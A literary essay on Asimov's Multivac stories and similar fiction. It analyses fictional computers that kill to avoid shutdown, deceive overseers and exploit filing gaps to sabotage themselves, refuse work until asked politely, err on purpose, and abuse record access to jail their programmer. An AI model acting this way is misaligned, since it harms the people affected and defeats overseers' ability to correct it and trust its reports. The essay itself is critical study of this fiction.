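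Both stories have a computer on the scale of the universe, a question that defeated earlier machines, and an ending in which the computer has the powers of God. In an afterword to a reprint of Brown's story, the publisher Jim Baen recalls that he first thought it was the same story as Asimov's, then decided that it only had the same plot.

The danger in Brown's story comes from how suddenly everything happens. People build the machine to answer questions, it becomes a god the moment they connect it, and within seconds it kills a man to stop him from turning it off. Asimov's computer takes ten trillion years to gain the power to create a universe, and by then nobody is left to threaten it or be threatened by it. Nobody in the story ever tries to turn it off, and it frightens only Adell and Lupov, who briefly think they have broken it.

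So the two stories don't really disagree about whether a godlike computer would be kind. Brown's machine harms a man as soon as he tries to turn it off. Asimov's AC has a far better record, with long ages of useful service and no recorded harm apart from overcrowding, but Asimov never has anyone try to turn it off.

Asimov certainly knew of "Answer" by 1987, when he co-edited an anthology that reprinted it. That doesn't show that he knew of it in 1956, and he said his own idea came to him complete.

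### Asimov's favorite

"The Last Question" was Asimov's favorite of his own stories. Asimov Reviews lists "The Bicentennial Man" as his second favorite and "The Ugly Little Boy" as his third. In a 1973 introduction, quoted in Open Culture's *Isaac Asimov's Favorite Story "The Last Question" Read by Leonard Nimoy* (2015), he said that he got the idea all at once, wrote the story "in white-heat" and "scarcely had to change a word".

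Asimov, or an editor, later changed a few words. Lupov gives the sun twenty billion years in the magazine and ten billion in the later text. "Analog computer" became "automatic computer", which corrects the mistake in the name. Jerrodd's daughter tells him to ask "it", meaning the Microvac, in the magazine, and "him" in the later text. Characters in the magazine don't call the computer "him" until the fourth scene, when it has become remote and almost divine, so the change makes it sound like a person much earlier. The magazine also calls Adell a "halfdrunken computer", which may be a slip, but in 1956 "computer" could still mean a person who did calculations for a living.

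Asimov's other reason for liking the story was its effect on readers. They often wrote to ask about a story that they thought might be his but whose title they couldn't remember. EncycloSearch includes his account of a desperate man who telephoned long-distance to ask about one. Asimov named the story before the man could describe it, which convinced the man that Asimov could read minds from a thousand miles away. In a headnote to *The Last Question*, Asimov wrote that readers never forget the ending and that the idea "seems to drown out everything", which he thought was as it should be. He also said that he had set himself a second task besides fitting trillions of years into a short story, but wouldn't name it for fear of spoiling the plot. He probably meant turning a computer into the creator of the universe.

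The Strasenburgh Planetarium in Rochester, New York, produced a show based on "The Last Question" in 1972 with the Abrams Planetarium in Michigan, according to Visit Rochester's *RMSC kicks off Strasenburgh Planetarium's 50th anniversary August 1* (2018). After a preview, Asimov wrote that the show had "finally convinced" him that this was his best story. He added that he privately believed it was the best science-fiction story anyone had ever written. The show went on to 45 other planetariums in 23 American states, and to Canada, Northern Ireland and Hong Kong. Asimov's *Letter from Isaac Asimov granting permission* (1972) allowed the planetarium in Denver to present it for a royalty.

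Sources disagree about when Leonard Nimoy, who played Spock in *Star Trek*, recorded the narration. Open Culture dates it to a 1966 adaptation at the Abrams Planetarium, while Visit Rochester says the producers added his voice in 1981. The later date is more likely, because Visit Rochester's announcement comes from the museum that runs the Strasenburgh Planetarium. The announcement also traces the story's origin to UNIVAC's forecast of the 1952 election, but this claim is less reliable. It fits "Franchise" much better, since "The Last Question" has nothing to do with elections.

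## "All the Troubles of the World" (1958): a computer that wants to die

The magazine *Super-Science Fiction* published "All the Troubles of the World" in April 1958. In the story, Multivac looks after people individually, and after fifty years it tries to destroy itself. The computers in "The Last Question", by contrast, work on one physics problem for trillions of years without complaining.

### Four billion files

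This Multivac fills Washington and has branches in every city and town on Earth. It directs the economy and helps scientists, but its most important job is to hold every known fact about every person. Each day it uses its four billion files to predict what these people will probably do the next day. Local Correction Departments receive the results for their own areas, and the Central Board of Corrections in Washington receives the full results in a stack of paper six inches thick, which no human could read. Bernard Gulliman, a politician in the fourth week of a one-year term as the Board's chairman, glances through it because he finds it amusing.

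Multivac gives each crime on the list a probability. Officials watch the likely criminal and the likely victim, and the probability normally drops. When the story opens, the day's list has two first-degree murders, neither above 15 percent, and both figures are already falling. The planet had only eight murders during the last chairman's term, and Gulliman wants to be the first with none. Officials are less successful at preventing lesser crimes. Multivac has been forecasting wife-beating for only about five years, and Gulliman guesses that 30 percent of the roughly two thousand cases on the list will still happen.

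Much of this success comes from people knowing about the forecasts. A generation has grown up expecting officers to arrive before a crime happens, so fewer people intend to commit one. As serious crime declines and Multivac's capacity grows, the officials have it look for smaller offenses.

They rarely need force. Elizabeth Manners remembers that when she was a girl, they telephoned a bank employee who was thinking of stealing fifty thousand dollars and told him to leave the money alone, which he did. The law doesn't allow them to arrest anyone just for planning a crime. Philip K. Dick had published a harsher version of the idea, "The Minority Report," in 1956. In *Datafictions*, Rieder and Völker describe how the police in that story detain people for crimes they haven't committed yet and give them no way to appeal or even to learn about the supposed offense.

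### The price of an answer

Parents update their children's files every year. At eighteen, people take over this duty in a public ceremony. In Baltimore, hundreds of them gather in a stadium after several days of physical and neurological tests. Randolph Hoch, the official in charge, asks them to write down "your innermost thoughts, your most secret deeds". He warns them that lying is useless because a few false answers won't fit the pattern of the rest, and a completely false set will have a distorted pattern that Multivac also recognizes.

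Hoch promises that only Multivac will see a person's answers, unless government officials need them to protect that person. The exception also covers stopping people before they commit a crime, which Hoch counts as protecting them because it spares them punishment.

Harold Quimby, who runs the complaints department at Baltimore's Multivac station, openly calls the machine "essentially an invader of privacy". People have gained prosperity, peace and safety in return for their privacy, but he thinks these are too abstract and that each person also needs a personal reward. So anyone can walk into a station, type a question in a booth, and have an answer within minutes. The answers aren't always certain, but they are the best available, and Quimby says what counts is that people believe in them.

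Most of the people in his line look anxious. Others want gossip about their neighbors, or are students trying to stump the computer with Russell's paradox, a logical puzzle about classes that do or don't contain themselves. Quimby doesn't mind, because Multivac files every question and learns something about the person who asked it, which he sees as another benefit to humanity. But the booths are supposed to make up for people's loss of privacy, and people give up more of it by using them.

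Nobody in the story objects to the arrangement. Even when officers surround the Manners family's house and refuse to explain why, the older son's first thought is that Multivac doesn't make mistakes. He suggests that his father may subconsciously resent his supervisor.

### A plot against itself

Ali Othman, Gulliman's coordinator, and his assistant Rafe Leemy have kept one crime off the chairman's list because they think an elected politician would panic and get in the way. The crime is much worse than murder, and Multivac has linked it to Joseph Manners, Elizabeth's mild-mannered husband. Asimov waits until near the end to reveal that the crime is the destruction of Multivac.

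Othman has Manners watched and then confined to his home. That evening, Manners's sons return from the ceremony where Michael, eighteen, became an adult while Ben, sixteen, watched from the gallery. An officer then arrests Manners, who correctly protests that this is illegal. The officer drags him away without telling him the charge. Ben, listening behind the door, remembers Hoch saying that anyone can bring a personal problem to Multivac. He leaves by the back way, where an officer looks at his papers and lets him through because the orders cover only his father.

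At the booth, Ben explains that his father is under arrest and asks how the family can help. Multivac prints instructions for him to take the expressway to Washington. There he is to tell the guards that he has a message for a Dr. Trumbull, go through a door labelled "Interior", find a tiny lever, and push it down when a certain light turns red. Ben can't see what this has to do with his father, but he trusts Multivac completely and sets off at a run.

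Othman later works out Multivac's plan. Pulling the lever would have burned out enough circuits to need a month of repairs. Multivac picked the Manners family because Ben looks exactly like one of Trumbull's pages, so the staff would let him in. Ben would ask for help only if his father, Joseph, was in trouble, so Multivac had to cause that trouble. It could do so because it keeps no separate file on anyone under eighteen. Ben's data is part of his father's file, so the officials mistook a danger from Ben for a danger from Joseph.

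Ben's ticket to the ceremony may also have been part of the plan, although Othman doesn't mention it. Ben's parents had applied for tickets and let him apply too, and "when Multivac chose among all the applicants", Ben got the ticket. That put him in the audience on the day of his father's arrest, where he heard that Multivac would help anyone who asked. The outing also left him with money. Asimov may have meant the ticket only as an example of how Multivac runs everything, but the coincidence is very convenient for the plan.

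### Why the officials kept making it worse

Five times in the story, somebody reports the probability that the crime will happen.

| Probability | What the officials have just done | What has changed for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3% | Nothing yet | He has no reason to ask Multivac for help. |
| 17.3% | Watched Joseph, then confined him to his home | He learns that his father is in trouble. |
| 22.4% | Arrested Joseph | He goes to the booth. |
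| 19.6% | Ordered a search for Ben | Officers start looking for him. |
| Under 4% | Read Multivac's answer to Ben | They know where he is going. |

Watching a suspect normally makes a crime harder to commit, but Joseph isn't planning one, and every measure against him gives Ben a stronger reason to go to the booth. Asimov doesn't explain why observation alone raised the probability of the crime when Ben knew nothing about it. Presumably it made an arrest more likely. Ben learns from the house arrest that something is wrong, and the actual arrest takes his father away, sends his mother into hysterics and leaves his brother too shocked to stop him.

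Othman sees the figure rising and admits that he doesn't know why. Leemy suggests that Manners has accomplices who now have to hurry. Othman answers that accomplices would scatter, and wonders why Multivac hasn't named any. But he still thinks the measures are too weak rather than misdirected, and he decides to try something "a bit more drastic". He thinks of Manners's son, Ben, only when an officer calls to say that the boy is missing. Five minutes after Othman orders a search, and before anyone has found Ben, the figure has dropped by almost three points. Multivac is evidently forecasting what the officials will do as well as the family.

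If Othman had left Manners alone, Ben would never have gone to the booth, so the original 12.3 percent must have included the chance that the officials would overreact to it. For most crimes Othman would have waited at that level, hoping for what he calls a "spontaneous correction", and waiting would probably have worked here too. His reason for acting sooner is sensible enough, since Leemy thinks that failure would be just about the end of the world, and few people would ignore a one-in-eight chance of that.

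Secrecy also helped the plan. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, criticizes the crime forecasts in the film version of *Minority Report* because people have no way to contest them, and because they predict an act without the state of mind that makes it a crime. Both criticisms fit the Manners family. Elizabeth asks for the charge so that they can fight it or explain, and the officials refuse. If they had said that somebody was going to damage Multivac, Ben might have wondered why it wanted him to go inside and push a lever. Ben also intends no harm, and would have committed the worst crime in history while trying to help his father.

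### How honesty spoiled the plan

Multivac's plan fails because of two instructions it can't overcome. It has to report the danger to itself with an accurate probability, even when the figure shows the officials that they are pursuing the wrong course. It also has to record the answer it gave Ben. Corrections officers reach the Baltimore station an hour after Ben has left, and Quimby gets them the record. Othman reads it and faints. When he comes round, he has a copy made and sends men after the boy. Ben is already inside Multivac, looking for the lever, when two of them lift him off the floor by his elbows.

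Multivac's own estimate of the plan's chance of success never reached one in four. Multivac seems to have gone ahead anyway, and to have reported the odds honestly to the people trying to stop the plan.

Othman expects Multivac to do better the next time it tries to die. He calls it "an amateur at the game" that will learn from practice to hide some facts and leave others out of the record. After that, any instruction it gives might be part of another attempt. Othman says Gulliman will probably be the last chairman.

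This may be too pessimistic. Multivac planned well where it was free to choose, as with the family and the lookalike, and failed where its instructions bound it. Practice would improve its planning but wouldn't obviously loosen the instructions, which held even though breaking them would have saved the plot. But Multivac has already found a way to mislead people without breaking its instructions. Othman says that it "carefully did not distinguish between father and son", and the filing rule meant that it didn't have to. It only had to leave the officials' mistake uncorrected. A system this large could have many more such gaps, and since nobody can read even one morning's report, people would have trouble finding them before Multivac does.

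Othman himself practices the kind of deceit he predicts from Multivac. He left a crime off Gulliman's list. When Gulliman demands to know why, Othman says he was looking into the matter before putting it on the official record. Asimov writes that he "half-truthed out of it". Othman and Multivac have worked together since they were both much younger, so Multivac could have learned deceit from him.

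### Is Multivac tired?

Gulliman asks what is wrong with Multivac and whether anyone can fix it. Othman doesn't think so, because Multivac is "too good". He means that it has grown so complicated that it reacts like a living thing rather than a machine. For fifty years people have asked it to take care of them, keep their secrets and "absorb our evil", and now they want to give it their diseases as well. Othman says that Multivac is carrying all the troubles of the world "and it is tired".

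Gulliman calls this madness, so Othman proposes a test. He types a question asking Multivac what it wants for itself more than anything else, which he says nobody has ever asked it. After a long pause, a small card comes out that reads "I want to die."

This answer is convincing evidence that Multivac has a wish. A fault might have produced Ben's instructions, but the same fault would be unlikely to produce this answer too. The word "die" suits the idea that Multivac has become something like a living thing, although it could have picked up the word from the billions of people whose innermost thoughts it has read.

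The question is a much weaker test of the cause. Multivac could have given the same answer if it was bored, lonely, sick of taking orders, or disgusted by what it knows about people. Othman admits that he has "never thought about this before", and he reaches his diagnosis within minutes, on a day when he has been sweating, shouting and fainting. He has spent nearly his whole career with Multivac and may understand it better than anyone, but he may also be describing himself.

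Multivac shows no sign of being overworked. The booths still answer within minutes, and the average number of crimes on the daily list has dropped 8 percent since Gulliman's first week. The booths, where people most literally bring their troubles to Multivac, use about five million of its quadrillion or more circuits, which is at most one in two hundred million. This doesn't prove that Multivac has spare capacity, because Asimov gives no figures for the economy or the crime forecasts, which are surely bigger jobs. But when Gulliman asked for an analysis of whether Multivac could take on disease as well, Multivac did the analysis itself and the result was favorable, which it should not have been if Multivac were running out of circuits.

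Othman's explanation makes more sense if the burden is what Multivac knows rather than how much it has to calculate. This is probably what he means, since his speech is about secrets, evil and care. Every adult on Earth confesses to Multivac once a year. Every day it has to work out which of them are about to beat, rob or kill somebody, and success brings no relief, because whenever crime drops the officials give it something else to look for. Asimov took his title from the speech and has no character offer another theory, which suggests that he wanted readers to accept Othman's, but the only evidence for it in the story is Othman's opinion.

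The plan doesn't quite match the wish, either, because it would lead to a month of repairs rather than death. Multivac may have been unable to arrange anything more final, or it may have expected that nobody would complete the repairs. The economy supplies Multivac's spare parts, and Gulliman believes that both the economy and the government would collapse if Multivac stopped for even a short time.

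If so, Multivac was willing to destroy civilization along with itself. In "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin reasons that the Machines have to protect themselves first, because losing them would do humanity the most harm. Losing Multivac would do at least as much harm, yet it plans its own destruction. Asimov gives this little attention. In the closing scene, he invites the reader to feel sorry for Multivac, which has kept people safe for decades and has now very nearly ruined them.

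After Othman says that the government must release the Manners family and pay them compensation, he mentions them only to explain how Multivac used them. Rieder and Völker leave stories about conscious machines out of their survey, partly because they think the subject distracts from more pressing problems with computers. The ending of "All the Troubles of the World" illustrates this concern. Most of the story is about a government that reads everyone's secrets and arrests an innocent man on a forecast, but once Multivac turns out to be unhappy, nobody returns to the question of whether it should have had the files.

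### What nobody asked

Othman says that nobody has asked his last question before. That is a little hard to believe after fifty years of questions, including those from students in the booths who were trying to be clever. But the officials certainly hadn't asked it, and they had also missed more practical questions.

During the crisis, Othman and Leemy ask each other why the probability is rising and why Multivac hasn't named any accomplices, but they never ask Multivac. They only request new figures. A sixteen-year-old with a family problem thinks of consulting the computer before the two specialists do. Multivac would probably have answered them honestly, since it couldn't avoid reporting the threat against it and later tells Othman exactly what it wants. If they had asked which member of the family was dangerous, they might have resolved the crisis that afternoon.

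Gulliman's humane plan for disease has the same weakness. Multivac would warn doctors about patients who were likely to develop diabetes, tuberculosis or cancer within a year. Gulliman asks whether Multivac is able to do this, and when the answer is yes, he thinks about how much the voters will like it. He doesn't consider whether Multivac is willing to do it, because he doesn't think of Multivac as something that could be unwilling.

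The new task of dealing with disease probably didn't start the plot, because Othman already has the 12.3 percent forecast before Gulliman reads the favorable report. Gulliman must have ordered the analysis for that report earlier, though Asimov doesn't say when, so Multivac may have known what was coming. The safest reading is that the new task would have made an existing problem worse.

The story ends with Multivac's answer, so nobody asks why it wants to die. Nor does anyone ask whether a lighter load would change its mind, though characters in some of Asimov's later short stories try gentler remedies for a strained computer. Nobody suggests granting the wish, either. People in this story can't imagine living without Multivac, unlike those in the 1975 story, who want to be rid of it.

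### The Sibyl in the jar

Asimov took the story's last line from an old tale about a sibyl, a prophetess of the ancient world. He described the tale as touching in his introduction to the story in *The Best Science Fiction of Isaac Asimov*. He made it longer, more intricate and more modern, but kept a punch line that was "exactly the one found in the ancient tale".

The tale is in the *Satyricon*, a first-century Roman novel by Petronius. Trimalchio, a rich and ignorant man showing off to his dinner guests, says that he once saw the Sibyl hanging in a jar at Cumae, near Naples. Whenever the boys there asked her what she wanted, she said that she wanted to die. In the modern translation on Exploring The Waste Land's *The Satyricon* (2002), her answer is the same four words that Multivac prints. T. S. Eliot used the passage as the epigraph to *The Waste Land* in 1922, so many readers in 1958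 would have recognized Asimov's ending.

Trimalchio doesn't say why the Sibyl wants to die, but the Roman poet Ovid gives the background. The god Apollo granted her as many years of life as there were grains in a heap of dust, but she forgot to ask for youth as well, so she grew older and smaller for centuries. *The Sibyl’s Wish*, a note on the legend, mentions a bronze bottle at Cumae that supposedly held her remains, and compares her to a girl in a German folktale who wished to live forever.

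A computer that forecasts the future is a natural replacement for a prophetess, and Asimov had already compared Multivac with the priestess at Delphi in "Jokester". But he changed the reason for the wish to die from a long life to the burden of human troubles. Unlike the Sibyl, Multivac is only about fifty, and whole factories make its spare parts, so old age is no threat to it. The boys at Cumae ask the Sibyl their question repeatedly, apparently for fun, and nothing comes of her answer, whereas Multivac is supposedly being asked for the first time, and its answer threatens the whole world.

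By his own account, Asimov started with an old punch line and worked toward it, so he needed a computer that wanted to die whether or not he thought real ones ever might. The reason he gave for the wish is better evidence of his opinion of computers than the wish itself, because the story didn't require that particular reason.

Some translated titles give away the ending. The 1960 Dutch version is titled "Ik wil sterven", or "I want to die". The title of a 1966 German version, "Attentat auf Multivac", reveals only an attempt to assassinate the computer.

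### Vonnegut's "EPICAC"

*EPICAC* (Vonnegut, 1950), published in *Collier's* more than seven years earlier, is also about a computer's suicide. EPICAC is a seven-ton military computer that covers about an acre of a college physics building. It does its war work sluggishly, with a sort of stammer, and new tubes don't help. One night the narrator, a mathematician, leaves its dials set at random, types in a question as a joke, and finds that he can talk to it. He tells it about Pat, the colleague he wants to marry. EPICAC writes her love poems, which he signs with his own name. By the time she is ready to accept him, EPICAC expects to marry her itself.

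The narrator tells EPICAC that women can't love machines because of fate. EPICAC types "Oh" and falls silent. During the night it short-circuits itself, leaving a message that it doesn't want to be a machine or think about war, and enough anniversary poems for the next five hundred years.

EBSCO's summary attributes EPICAC's suicide to its dislike of war and its wish to be human and think about love. There is also a mechanical cause. The narrator mentions earlier that EPICAC would destroy itself trying to solve a problem that had no solution, and in its message EPICAC describes being a machine as the one problem it can't solve. Vonnegut lets the reader accept either explanation or both.

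EPICAC works slowly from the start, a sign of unhappiness that nobody knows how to interpret, while Multivac performs perfectly until the day it tries to die. EPICAC acts alone, because the narrator has forgotten to turn it off, and hurts only its owners. Multivac needs a boy to push the lever and would have ruined millions of lives. EPICAC explains its reasons over yards of paper tape, so they are much clearer than Multivac's. Asimov could easily have read EPICAC's story in *Collier's*, but the only source he named was the Sibyl.

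## Short stories about what Multivac wants for itself, 1955 to 1983

In two much lighter stories that Asimov published after "All the Troubles of the World", people try to help a malfunctioning Multivac and settle on good manners and time off. In two others, from 1955 and 1977, Multivac shows a wish of its own that nobody is prepared for.

| Story | First readers | What the machine needs | Who recognizes the need | Remedy |
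|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Question" (1955) | Computer professionals | To know who it is | Nobody, though one technician suspects that it thinks | None |
| "Key Item" (1968) | Science-fiction fans | Courtesy | One of the people trying to repair it | Saying "please" |
| "Point of View" (1975) | Boy Scouts | Time to play | An engineer's thirteen-year-old son | An hour or two off each day |
| "True Love" (1977) | Airline passengers | A partner | Only the machine itself | It takes the woman its programmer was looking for |

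### "Question"

In "Question", Multivac regularly has periods when nobody gives it a problem, and the technicians say it is then "on its own". Its circuits connect pieces of stored information at random, and occasionally the result is startling enough to set scientists to work. Ben, one of two technicians taking a coffee break inside the machine, dislikes these periods because he wonders what Multivac is thinking about. Joe Cialli, who has worked there since before Multivac could talk, compares them to giving a person some hours off to think quietly. Ben takes this as an admission that Multivac can think. Joe replies that he was using a metaphor and that random electrical noise picks the connections.

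Multivac then announces that George Washington was the father of his country but had no children. Joe laughs and explains that Multivac had both facts and joined them with "but" because they seem to contradict each other. Ben thinks Multivac sounded surprised. Joe says that's impossible because its voice has no inflection, though by now Joe, like Ben, is calling Multivac "he".

Ben points out that the machine has progressed from punched patterns to print, to words on a screen, to speech. He asks when it will stop being a machine and become a person. Joe says Ben might as well ask when a piano will write a symphony because people keep tuning it better. Joe then asks how anyone could tell if Multivac were alive. As Ben lifts his hand to put Multivac back to work, it starts repeating "Who am I". Joe grabs the lever and shuts the machine off.

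Asimov clearly means this to prove Ben right. Joe could argue that a machine with all the world's knowledge must have the sentence "Who am I" stored somewhere, and that a random process might turn it up. But that wouldn't easily explain why Multivac keeps repeating the question, and Joe doesn't try to explain it. He has just asked for a sign of life, but he silences Multivac when it gives him one, and its only question goes unanswered.

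The story's first readers were mostly people who built, sold or used computers. In Computers and Automation, the page before the story advertised the real Univac for handling payrolls and inventories, and a contribution to the readers' forum two pages after the story was headed "Computer 'Thinking'". Many of these readers must have given Joe's explanation to nervous visitors, so they were partly the target of the joke.

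### Why Asimov withdrew it

Asimov explained his decision in "Plagiarism", a 1985 magazine editorial later collected in *Gold*. He doesn't name either story or the other writer, but the details match "Question" and Robert Sherman Townes's "Problem for Emmy" (*Startling Stories*, June 1952). Asimov writes that the two stories were completely different except for the climax in the last sentence, and that he didn't remember reading the earlier one but could have, because he owned an anthology that contained it. He promised that his own story would never appear again in any form, and the other writer accepted this.

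The anthology was probably *Science-Fiction Thinking Machines*, edited by Groff Conklin. According to An SF and Fantasy Bibliography's *Question*, the book included both Townes's story and Asimov's "Robbie", which would explain why Asimov owned a copy.

Asimov knew that such resemblances could be pure coincidence. He and Theodore Sturgeon had once sent the same editor stories that relied on the same double meaning, although they hadn't discussed their work with each other. The characters were called Drake and Vera in one story and Derek and Verna in the other. Asimov's story had arrived second, so he changed it, which he thought spoiled it. He believed a writer had to avoid even the appearance of plagiarism, so he gave up "Question", the first Multivac story.

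Asimov used the situation again, though, in "Think!" (1977), which is about a different computer. Three scientists are testing a device that picks up thoughts. While no brain is connected to it, they hear "At last!" and then "I'm Mi-", the start of the computer's name, Mike. One of them immediately tears the wires apart. As in "Question", the computer gets out a few words about itself before a frightened human cuts it off, but this time the scientists accept that it can think, and they wonder what to do now.

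### "Key Item" and "Point of View"

In "Key Item", Multivac stops answering, and the people who maintain it can't find a fault. One of them realizes that the computer has become human enough to expect politeness. They have been giving it orders without saying "please", and it works again once they add the word.

"Key Item" appeared in the July 1968 issue of *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. An SF and Fantasy Bibliography's *Key Item* lists it on pages 76 to 79. The index of Fantasy & Science Fiction seems to class it as a vignette, a form Asimov often used for jokes. Fantasy Literature's *The Winds of Change… and Other Stories by Isaac Asimov*, a review of a later collection, notes that most of the vignettes there lead up to terrible puns. The whole of "Key Item" similarly leads up to one word that every child has to learn, though it isn't a pun.

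The joke has a serious side, because people say "please" to somebody who could refuse, and the staff have just discovered that Multivac can. They have no other way to make it work, so saying "please" is good manners but also an admission that they need Multivac more than it needs them. Multivac could presumably refuse to work again and demand more than a word.

"Point of View" came out in July 1975 in *Boys' Life*, the magazine of the Boy Scouts of America. Its hero, Roger, is thirteen, about the age of many of the magazine's readers. He lives with his family on Multivac's grounds, in a small city of people who work with the machine. One Sunday he finds his father, an engineer, trying to find out why Multivac has begun to give different answers to the same question.

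Over hamburgers, his father explains why this is so hard to fix. Multivac is "half-smart, like an idiot", so it can make very complicated mistakes but can't explain them. If it were as smart as a person, it could tell the engineers what was wrong, and if it were as dumb as an ordinary machine, its mistakes would be simple and easy to catch. The engineers don't know how to make it smarter, and they don't dare make it dumber because the world's problems need all the intelligence it has. They can't shut it down for a thorough check either, since it already has a backlog. His father worries most that some wrong answers get past them, and that acting on one could lead to disaster years later.

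Roger suggests that Multivac may be more like a kid than an idiot. A kid who had to do homework for hours and hours would get tired and "feel rotten enough to make mistakes, maybe even on purpose". He proposes giving Multivac an hour or two a day without problems to solve. His father tries the idea on a pocket computer, using some invented mathematics, and finds that it "makes a kind of sense". He reasons that twenty-two reliable hours are better than twenty-four doubtful ones. He then asks Roger, as though the boy were the expert, whether he is sure, and Roger answers that "a kid's got to play, too".

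Asimov prepares for this answer on the first page. When Roger arrives, his father has been working on the problem for nine hours, and his boss tells him that he isn't doing any good anymore and should eat, take a nap and come back. Neither man realizes that the same advice might apply to Multivac, but Roger does because he is a child, a flattering idea for the story's Boy Scout readers.

The story ends before anyone tries the cure. The engineers could test it by asking Multivac the same questions again after a rest, but that would be a weaker test than Roger's father assumes, because wrong answers that matched would go undetected. Nobody asks Multivac what is wrong. Roger's father thinks it isn't smart enough to diagnose itself, which may be true, but it might still be able to say whether it wanted a break.

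Asimov Reviews calls "Point of View" a poor man's version of "Key Item", and "Key Item" a poor man's version of "All the Troubles of the World". The ranking is reasonable, though the wording is harsh for two very short stories, one of them written for children. According to Author Wars' *Point of View*, Asimov's science-fiction magazine reprinted the story in 1979, so at least one editor thought it would also interest adults.

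### Would manners and rest have helped in 1958?

Saying "please" to Multivac or giving it two hours off, the remedies in two later stories, probably wouldn't help much in "All the Troubles of the World". In that story, the coordinator Ali Othman thinks Multivac is tired of people's secrets and evil, which neither remedy would take away. The remedies suit the later stories because Asimov gives Multivac milder complaints there, rudeness in the first and overwork in the second, and doesn't make it suffer from what it knows.

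Rest is still the more serious of the two ideas, because two hours a day would take up a twelfth of Multivac's working time when there is already a backlog. Roger also raises the possibility that Multivac is making mistakes on purpose, which comes close to the deceit that Othman expects. If he is right, a machine that everyone depends on is deliberately giving answers that could cause a disaster. His father doesn't pursue this possibility, which might well have been the main plot in a story for adults but here is a passing remark about homework.

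"Question" raises another difficulty with rest, because Multivac already has time off in that story and uses it to start asking who it is. Roger imagines Multivac chuckling and whirring to itself, while Ben would expect it to be thinking and would be frightened.

In his introduction to *The Complete Robot* (1982), Asimov recalls that in his teens he read stories about robot monsters and a smaller group he calls "Robot-as-Pathos", in which cruel humans mistreated lovable robots. "Point of View" is a mild version of the second kind, in which Multivac is overworked rather than treated cruelly.

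Asimov's 1956 story "Someday", which he places among the stories with clear pathos, treats rudeness to a machine seriously. Two boys kick and insult the Bard, an old storytelling machine, then leave it alone in the room. It starts a story about a little computer whose cruel "step-people" strike it and call it useless. The little computer learns that there are other computers, wiser and more powerful than its owners, and that they will keep gaining wisdom and power "until someday". The Bard jams there and repeats the last word. The Bard is not Multivac, but its complaint is close to the one in "Key Item". Because nobody hears the complaint, nobody can put things right with a "please", and it ends up sounding like a threat.

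### "True Love"

The narrator of "True Love" is Joe, a program in the worldwide Multivac system. The story appeared in February 1977 in *American Way*, American Airlines' in-flight magazine, and ends with Joe looking ahead to Valentine's Day. The tone is light, as in a holiday piece, but Joe does more deliberate harm than the machines in the other stories in this group.

Joe's programmer, Milton Davidson, is nearly forty and has never found the right woman. He tells Joe to find her in the data that Multivac holds on every human being. Joe eliminates all the men, then narrows down about 3.8 billion women by age, intelligence, height and other criteria, including Milton's dislike of red hair. After two weeks 235 are left. Eight of them closely resemble three beauty-contest winners whose pictures Milton has brought in. Joe secretly rearranges jobs so that these eight come to work near Milton,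 one at a time, in alphabetical order. Milton takes them out, but it never works, and when he can't understand why, Joe asks whether he pleases them.

Milton decides that Joe has to know him completely. For weeks he describes his childhood, his family and the women he admired from a distance, and he adjusts Joe to think as he does. He also has Joe arrange psychiatric examinations for the remaining 227 women. Joe's sentences, short and stiff at first, grow longer and start to sound like Milton's. Joe finds a perfect match, Charity Jones, who works at a library in Wichita. But Joe says that her data fits "ours", and soon afterwards says that it fit "me".

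Joe arranges Charity's transfer, then has Milton arrested for an offense Milton committed ten years earlier and mentioned while describing his life. Milton can't expose Joe without making his own position worse. Charity is due on February 14, and Joe plans to tell her, "I am Joe, and you are my true love."

This wish is probably not the machine's own. Joe has to ask what true love is, and Milton tells it not to bother because the matter is abstract. Joe begins to want Charity only after Milton has made it as much like himself as he can, so the wish looks like a copy of his. Its methods also seem to come from Milton. Joe mentions several times that it wasn't designed to move people around for personal reasons and can do so only because Milton arranged it. Milton taught it to use other people's jobs and private records to get a partner, and it then used the same methods on him.

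Joe can still do harm, because it can reach everyone's records and change where they work, and apparently nobody but Milton was watching it. Joe was the one who realized that a woman would have to like Milton in return, yet it never asks whether Charity could love a computer program, and it assumes that looks won't matter to her. Vonnegut's EPICAC also fell in love through its operator, but it left the woman to the man and destroyed itself, while Joe gets rid of the man to keep the woman for itself.

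In *The Complete Robot*, Asimov groups "True Love" with "Point of View" and "Think!" because he thinks the computers in them have enough intelligence and personality to count as robots. If so, Joe is a robot without the First Law, since it sends its own programmer to jail. Asimov's note on another story in the book, about self-driving cars, admits that it has no hint of the Three Laws and more than a hint of the robot as a menace, which is also true of "True Love".

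### Multivac after its destruction

In January 1975, *The New York Times* published the story in which people destroy Multivac. Asimov evidently regarded the destruction as final only within that story, since he went on publishing others about Multivac. "Point of View", in which Roger asks for Multivac to have time to play, appeared six months later, followed by "True Love", "It Is Coming" (1979) and "Potential" (1983).

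The last two stories are more about what people want from Multivac than what it wants for itself. In "It Is Coming", something is approaching Earth from space and people rely on Multivac to help them deal with it. A LibraryThing reader calls the story a highlight of the 1983 collection and a very different take on alien invasion. Asimov wrote it for Field Enterprises, a media company that syndicated it to newspapers, according to An SF and Fantasy Bibliography's *It Is Coming*. Many newspaper readers wouldn't have known the earlier Multivac stories, so it had to make sense without them.

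"Potential" appeared in February 1983 in *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine*, whose readers were much more likely to know Multivac. Twenty-eight years after Multivac first asked who it was, Asimov had it working on other people's questions again, as a research tool for scientists looking for genes that might make a person telepathic. Author Wars' *Potential* lists the story as a nominee for best short story in the 1984 readers' poll of *Locus*, a science-fiction trade magazine.

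## "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975): people destroy the computer that keeps them safe

"All the Troubles of the World" ends with Multivac wanting to die. In "The Life and Times of Multivac," published nearly seventeen years later, the computer guards its life carefully, but a man named Ronald Bakst destroys it. He acts for people who have complained about Multivac for years, and they are silent when he has finished.

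### A commission from a newspaper

The New York Times Magazine commissioned "The Life and Times of Multivac", the first fiction that the newspaper had both commissioned and published. Asimov's title was "Mathematical Games", also the name of Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*, but he came to like the new title after the story was published. The original title refers to the hobby that Bakst uses against Multivac, while the new one hints at the ending because it sounds like the biography of somebody who has died.

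A short preface follows Asimov's byline in Creative Computing's reprint, and its remark that science fiction has reached the "somewhat dubious" height of academic acceptance sounds like him. The writer thinks people can't discuss man versus machine clearly in present-day terms because they bring in "numerous emotional hangups and side issues". So he makes the problem "stark and simple" by moving it several centuries ahead, to a time when a catastrophe has ended today's world, technology has saved the few survivors, and the machine is more powerful than anyone in 1975 could imagine.

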